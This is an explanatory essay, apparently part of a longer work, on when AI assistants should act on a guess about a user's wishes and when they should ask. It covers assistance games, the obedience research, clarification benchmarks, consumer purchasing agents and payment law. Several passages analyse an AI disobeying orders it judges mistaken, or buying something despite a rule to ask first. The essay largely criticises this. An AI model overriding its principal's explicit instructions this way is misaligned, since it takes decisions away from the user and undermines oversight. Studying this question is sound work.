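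*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two problems with a robot that learns what a person wants only by watching her. The robot might adopt her goals as its own and start wanting coffee in the morning, but this is easy to prevent by giving it the fixed aim of serving her. The harder problem is that when she makes coffee efficiently, she is not teaching the robot how to make it. The robot would learn more if she explained the steps and it could ask her what the buttons do.

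Their solution is a game for two players, a human and a robot, which researchers now call an assistance game. It works as follows:

- Both players receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ). It depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a<sub>H</sub>, the robot's action a<sub>R</sub> and a parameter θ.
- θ describes what the human wants. She knows its value, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible value.
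- At each step, both players see the state of the world, act, and see what the other has done. The robot can then revise its probabilities.

Fern and colleagues published a similar model in 2014, but it treated the human as part of the robot's surroundings. In the 2016 game she is a player, so she can choose her actions partly to teach the robot. She and the robot share a reward, which gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn without any rule requiring it.

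In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. A robot that has watched her then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that took this choice at face value would conclude that she probably likes paperclips much better and make 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can infer that she has little preference and make 50 of each, worth 50.

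Her choice of items is then partly a message to the robot. Similarly, if Ines knows that the shopping program learns from her orders, she can buy a different brand to show it that she is tired of the old one. But she placed most of the orders in her record before she had the program, so they were not messages to anyone.

The game has no step in which the human permits the robot to act. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the robot with the agents economists study, who have desires of their own. In their view, a machine's goals diverge from its principal's entirely because she knows something it does not. This suggests that a robot that knew θ would have nothing left to ask her. One could reply that θ can include a wish to decide for herself, since the reward depends on who does what as well as on the result. The program might learn, for example, that Ines likes to choose her mother's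 presents, and leave them to her. But it would do so because it had estimated that she wanted this, not because the decision was hers.

### Obeying an order or correcting it

Tom had no word from Ines about the offer, but a program may have an explicit order that seems to conflict with what she wants. Suppose she usually buys 4 packs of coffee filters and one day types 40. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, compare a robot that always follows orders with one that treats orders as evidence of a person's preferences and does what seems best by those preferences. They measure the benefit of the second approach by the autonomy advantage,

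Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(person's order)],

which is the average extra reward from doing what the robot chooses instead of what the person ordered.

Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model of the person, if it makes the best use of that model, earns on average at least as much reward as one that always obeys her. It earns more unless she always gives the best possible order, but only by sometimes disobeying. The worse her orders are, the more it eventually gains, although bad orders also make it slower to learn what she wants.

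The result depends heavily on whether the model is correct. Suppose the program models Ines's preferences using only price, quality and delivery time. She orders an expensive machine because she is boycotting the maker of the cheap one. Nothing in the model can explain her order, so the program will treat it as a mistake. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than one that follows every order. If the model instead includes things the person does not care about, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that follows every order. They conclude that designers should make robots err on the side of obedience for now.

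Even a robot that is right to disobey gives the person what she wants by refusing what she ordered, not by carrying out her decision. She may welcome that if she typed 40 packs instead of 4, since she never decided to buy 40, but less so if she meant 40 and would have regretted it. The robot in this model can only obey or disobey, so it cannot take the obvious step of asking her whether she meant 4.

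### Helping without being able to speak

For years researchers could solve assistance games only when there were very few possible goals, such as which gemstones a person wanted to collect. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the computer game Minecraft that helps a player build a house without having seen the plan, which could be any of more than 10<sup>400</sup>. The assistant uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the player will do next. It then tests sequences of moves against these predictions and picks a promising one.

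When a simulated player built alone, the job took 245 placements and removals of blocks. With the assistant it took 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. Real players rated helpfulness out of 5, and on average they gave the assistant 3.1, a program trained to imitate a human helper 1.7, and an expert human 4.0. In one case, the assistant built the walls too tall. When the player removed one block, the assistant worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks.

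This assistant can only move, place blocks and remove them, so it cannot ask the player what she wants. It acts on its best guess and waits for her to object. She can see every block and undo a mistake in a second, so she has something like Pettit's virtual control over the parts of the house she did not build. Acting first would be much riskier for a program that sends emails to her employer.

### When to act and when to ask

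Suppose a purchase that Ines wants is worth 10 to her, one she does not want costs her 50, and answering a question costs her 1. Let p be the probability that she wants the purchase. If the program buys without asking, the expected value is

10p − 50(1 − p).

If it asks, and buys only if she says yes, the expected value is

10p − 1.

When the program is 90% sure, acting is worth 9 − 5 = 4 and asking is worth 9 − 1 = 8. Acting is better only if 50(1 − p) is less than 1, which means the program must be more than 98% sure.

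| Probability that Ines wants the purchase | Value of buying without asking | Value of asking | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −47 | −0.5 | Do nothing |
| 50% | −20 | 4 | Ask |
| 90% | 4 | 8 | Ask |
| 98% | 8.8 | 8.8 | Either |
| 99% | 9.4 | 8.9 | Buy |

How much Ines would enjoy the purchase doesn't affect whether the program should buy or ask, because if she wants it, she gets it either way. The choice depends only on how much harm a mistake would do and how much the question would bother her. If she could return an unwanted machine for free, reducing the harm of a mistake to 5, the program could buy without asking whenever it was more than 80% sure she wanted it.

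*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of calculation into a method for language models. The model lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then predicts how the user would answer a question under each interpretation, and estimates how much the answer would improve its action. It asks the question only when that improvement is worth the user's trouble.

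They tested the method on cooking tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences. A model trained specifically to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also outperformed a program that always asked by about six percentage points, so extra questions do not guarantee a better result. In a separate test on ambiguous questions, where the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards, the method asked less and relied more on corrections. Real users may be less patient and less consistent than simulated ones.

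The calculation also assumes that people read what they approve. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, reports Anthropic's finding that users of its coding tool Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts, and that people who see many prompts stop paying close attention. A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been fine. But suppose Ines notices an unwanted purchase only some of the time when the program asks, with probability k. Asking is then better than acting only if

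50(1 − p)k > 1.

At 90% confidence, k must be above 20%. At 97%, it must be above 67%, so a question she will barely read may not be worth asking.

The calculation accounts for mistakes and interruptions but not for authority. Its result is the same whether Ines installed the program or a stranger secretly connected it to her account. If she had told her program never to buy anything without her approval, and it estimated a 99% chance that she wanted the coffee machine, the calculation would still favour buying it. One could add a penalty for exceeding her permission, and in this case any penalty above 0.5 would make the program ask. But if it could not reach her before a sale ended, a good enough bargain would outweigh any fixed penalty. The program would then be weighing her instruction against other considerations, when she presumably meant it to settle the matter.

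### What developers tell their models

Developers mostly leave this balance to the model's judgment. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions to use good judgment where their instructions do not explicitly cover the situation. It adds that models should also remain faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

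*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) reports the example of a user who has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant, and now asks it to write to her colleagues about changing the restaurant. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message. She has not asked it to, but hardly anyone would want software to break this news for her. Confirming guesses is a sensible rule, but it would be rather silly to ask her whether to mention the pregnancy. The guess also only limits how the assistant carries out a task she has given it, so acting on it needs no further authority from her.

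An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes an example of a riskier guess, in which a user asks an assistant to clean up her desktop and it deletes all the files. Under that version, models should consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice.

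*Claude's Constitution*, which Askell and Carlsmith wrote with several colleagues, describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models. It defines Claude's "principals" as those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the businesses that build products with Claude, and the users. According to the document, Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, reading requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". It should not assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but it should not ask more questions than necessary in simple tasks.

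One of the document's examples separates knowing what someone wants from having permission to do it. A user asks Claude to fix a bug, and Claude notices others. She probably wants all of her code to work, so Claude should tell her about the other bugs, but not necessarily fix them. Even if Claude is right about her goal, she still gets to decide what happens to the rest of her code. The document also notes that people have standards they wouldn't think to mention, such as wanting the program to stay in the same programming language. It is better for Claude to act on this kind of guess, because the guess helps it interpret the task she set and doesn't extend that task.

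### How often models ask

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested models on a joint task in which a helper tells the model which piece to place, and some pieces are easy to confuse. GPT-5 asked for clarification in 16.7% of turns with pictures and 23.8% of turns with text. The later GPT-5.5 asked less often, in 6.2% and 8.8% of turns respectively. The models asked more often when their own estimates of which piece the helper meant were more spread out.

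Extra reasoning does not seem to help either. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications when allowed to reason for longer. The models apparently used the extra effort to improve their answer to the question as they had understood it. A surrogate who thinks very hard about what his principal wants may make the same mistake, since each new argument makes it seem less necessary to call and ask.

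Agents can be trained to ask when instructions are vague. *CLEAT* (2026) describes one that learned to do so in 85.6% of such cases. An agent could score 100% on that measure by always asking, so the researchers also tested whether theirs recognized complete instructions. It correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reviews other tests, including one with 285 incomplete tasks in which models' strategies for asking differed widely.

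*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the replies of research agents into those that ask a question, those that state an assumption and go ahead, and those that show no sign of having noticed a gap in the request. For a written report, stating the assumption is a reasonable compromise between asking and guessing silently. If the agent writes "I have assumed you mean the 2025 prices", the reader can correct it before she relies on the result. For a purchase, stating the assumption would help only if she saw it before the agent paid.

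It is also difficult to tell a hidden preference from no preference at all. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) instructs an agent to consider whether a real user would be happy with any valid option or probably has something specific in mind, in which case "you would be guessing on their behalf". If Ines does not care which colour the filters are, the program cannot guess wrongly, and a question would only waste her time.

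Researchers also disagree about why asking is good. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues value a question only for how much it improves the result, so a question that would not change the action has no value. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores models on how well they support people's control over their own affairs, and generally counts a clarifying question as supportive when crucial information is missing, even if the model could have guessed. But a model loses 4 of its 10 points if its questions miss the most important gap. That penalty seems right, because a program that asks Ines about the colour of the machine and then picks the price itself gives her little control.

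### How well a model can predict one person

The case for acting without asking depends on how well a program can predict what a particular user wants. Researchers study this with "digital twins", language models used to predict how a real person would answer questions, based on information about her. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset for this purpose, in which 2,058 Americans answered hundreds of questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and reactions to prices.

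According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), twins built from these data predicted people's answers with an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people's earlier answers matched their later ones. These figures imply that people were consistent with themselves only about 82% of the time. Some of the twins' errors may therefore have been on questions where the person had no settled view, and even asking her would not have produced a stable answer.

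It matters more whether the twins had learned anything about the individual. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins that had a rich record of each person with models that had only demographic facts, such as age and sex. It used a measure of closeness on which constantly predicting the lowest answer would score 0.5 if the true answers were spread evenly over the scale. The results were:

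| What the prediction used | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.746 |
| A rich record of the person | 0.748 |

The rich record added 0.002 to the demographic score, which was not statistically significant. If these twins were buying for Ines, they would act more like Petra with her survey than like Marek, hardly responding to anything that sets Ines apart from similar people.

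However, someone who has bought the same filters every six weeks for three years is probably much easier to predict than someone answering an unfamiliar survey question about economics. An agent with 72% accuracy overall may also still be very sure of some predictions. It should not buy whatever it predicts, since in the earlier example acting at 72% confidence loses 6.8 on average, but it could act on the few predictions that really are more than 98% certain and ask about the rest. To do this, it must judge accurately how likely each prediction is to be right, which is a separate ability from predicting well on average.

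### What consumer agents may do

By late 2026, agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse could buy things and send messages for ordinary users. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, Muse makes a plan once the user sets a goal and keeps working on it after she closes the app. It also remembers what she has told it and makes suggestions without being asked. For example, it may turn a saved recipe into a shopping list, or consider a guest's diet when planning a party.

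Muse requests the user's approval before it sends a message or completes a purchase. A separate system called Sentinel controls its access to the internet and to connected services. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse can suggest an action, but Sentinel determines whether to allow it, block it or send it to the user for approval. Gear Live (2026) adds that users set how much access each connected app gets, and that Muse keeps a record of its actions.

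Unlike in the act-or-ask calculation, Muse's confidence about what the user wants is not enough for it to make the purchase, however confident it is. If the system works as Meta describes, Muse would show Ines the coffee machine and wait for her approval. Its guess would still matter, because people often accept what they are shown, and she might never see the machines it left out. She would also be approving the purchase as a whole, which may include a seller and a delivery date she has not thought about.

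Muse uses Stripe's checkout service. At shops that do not accept the service directly, Stripe issues a single-use virtual card "scoped to the approved purchase". According to The Paypers, the service also offers free returns on eligible purchases. In terms of the earlier calculation, the card makes it harder for the program to exceed its permission, and the returns reduce the cost of its mistakes.

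ChatGPT's settings for connected apps give users more choice. As OpenAI describes them, a user may be able to have ChatGPT always ask, let it read information but ask before it changes anything, or let it approve low-risk actions automatically. Under the last setting, she has authorized a class of actions in advance and leaves it to the software to judge which actions belong to it. An automatic approval is therefore not a confirmation, because she has not seen the action. What Ines has authorized and confirmed can differ even when the same coffee machine arrives:

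| What Ines has done | Has she authorized the purchase? | Has she confirmed that she wants it? |
|---|---|---|
| She read the details and approved the machine | Yes | Yes |
| She tapped "approve" without reading | Yes | Yes, but her answer is poor evidence |
| She told the program to replace broken appliances for up to 200 euros, and the machine costs 150 | Yes | No |
| She let it suggest purchases but required her approval for each, and it bought the machine anyway | No | No |

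### Who is bound by the purchase

In *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, Johnson and Powers compare computer programs with stockbrokers and lawyers, who act for clients within a role. A client can sue a human agent who falls below the expected standard of diligence or exceeds his authority. Johnson and Powers suggest that society should develop such standards for computer agents too, perhaps before anyone puts the agents to work. They note, however, that a stockbroker often has a duty to keep his information about the client up to date, while the quality of a program's information depends on how the program works and what its user has told it.

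The law on actual authority does not fit programs well, because it depends on what an agent reasonably believes. A comment in the American Law Institute's current Restatement avoids this problem by treating programs as instruments of their users that cannot be legal agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every American state has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no one was aware of their actions. If Ines has set her program to replace broken appliances, she has probably bought the machine, whether or not the program guessed her wishes correctly.

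Courts have held people to automated deals that they would not have confirmed themselves. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), programs on a trading platform exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform cancelled the trades when it discovered them, and a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that the platform had broken its contract by doing so. Professional trading differs greatly from household shopping, but the case suggests that a court may start from how people set up their programs and what they agreed to, rather than what they would have wanted at the time of the trade.

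The outcome is less clear if the program ignores Ines's requirement that it ask first. The shop could argue that by connecting her account and card, she led the shop to treat the program's orders as hers. She could answer that she never gave the program permission to buy. If she likes the machine and keeps it, the dispute will probably never arise, and keeping it would have much the same effect as ratifying the purchase.

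Under American payment law, the outcome of a purchase can affect whether it counts as unauthorized. The Truth in Lending Act limits what a cardholder owes for unauthorized use of her credit card, which it defines as use by another person who has no actual, implied or apparent authority, and from which the cardholder receives no benefit. A cardholder who keeps a coffee machine that an AI agent bought for her has presumably benefited, so she would have trouble calling the purchase unauthorized even if she never allowed it. It is uncertain whether a program counts as another person. The test also concerns benefit rather than her wishes, so a correct guess matters only because people usually keep what they wanted.

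European law relies more on consent. Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (2015), a payment is authorized only if the payer has consented to it, and a wish she never expressed is not consent. She and her bank may agree, however, that she can consent afterwards. European consumers can return most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, which protects Ines from a wrong guess whether or not she had given the program permission.

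Payment companies are trying to let shops check what a user has permitted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, distinguishes between a user's signed approval of a particular basket and a signed instruction she gives in advance, such as to buy concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. She confirms the purchase itself only when she approves the basket, because the advance instruction just authorizes the agent to buy. A proposal in Fortune (2026) would have retailers check each purchase against a signed record of the rule the user approved. A rule against buying would stop the sale even if the program had access to her account, and a bank transfer could require fresh confirmation. A shop would then refuse to sell Ines's program the coffee machine if she had not allowed it to buy anything, however much she wanted one.
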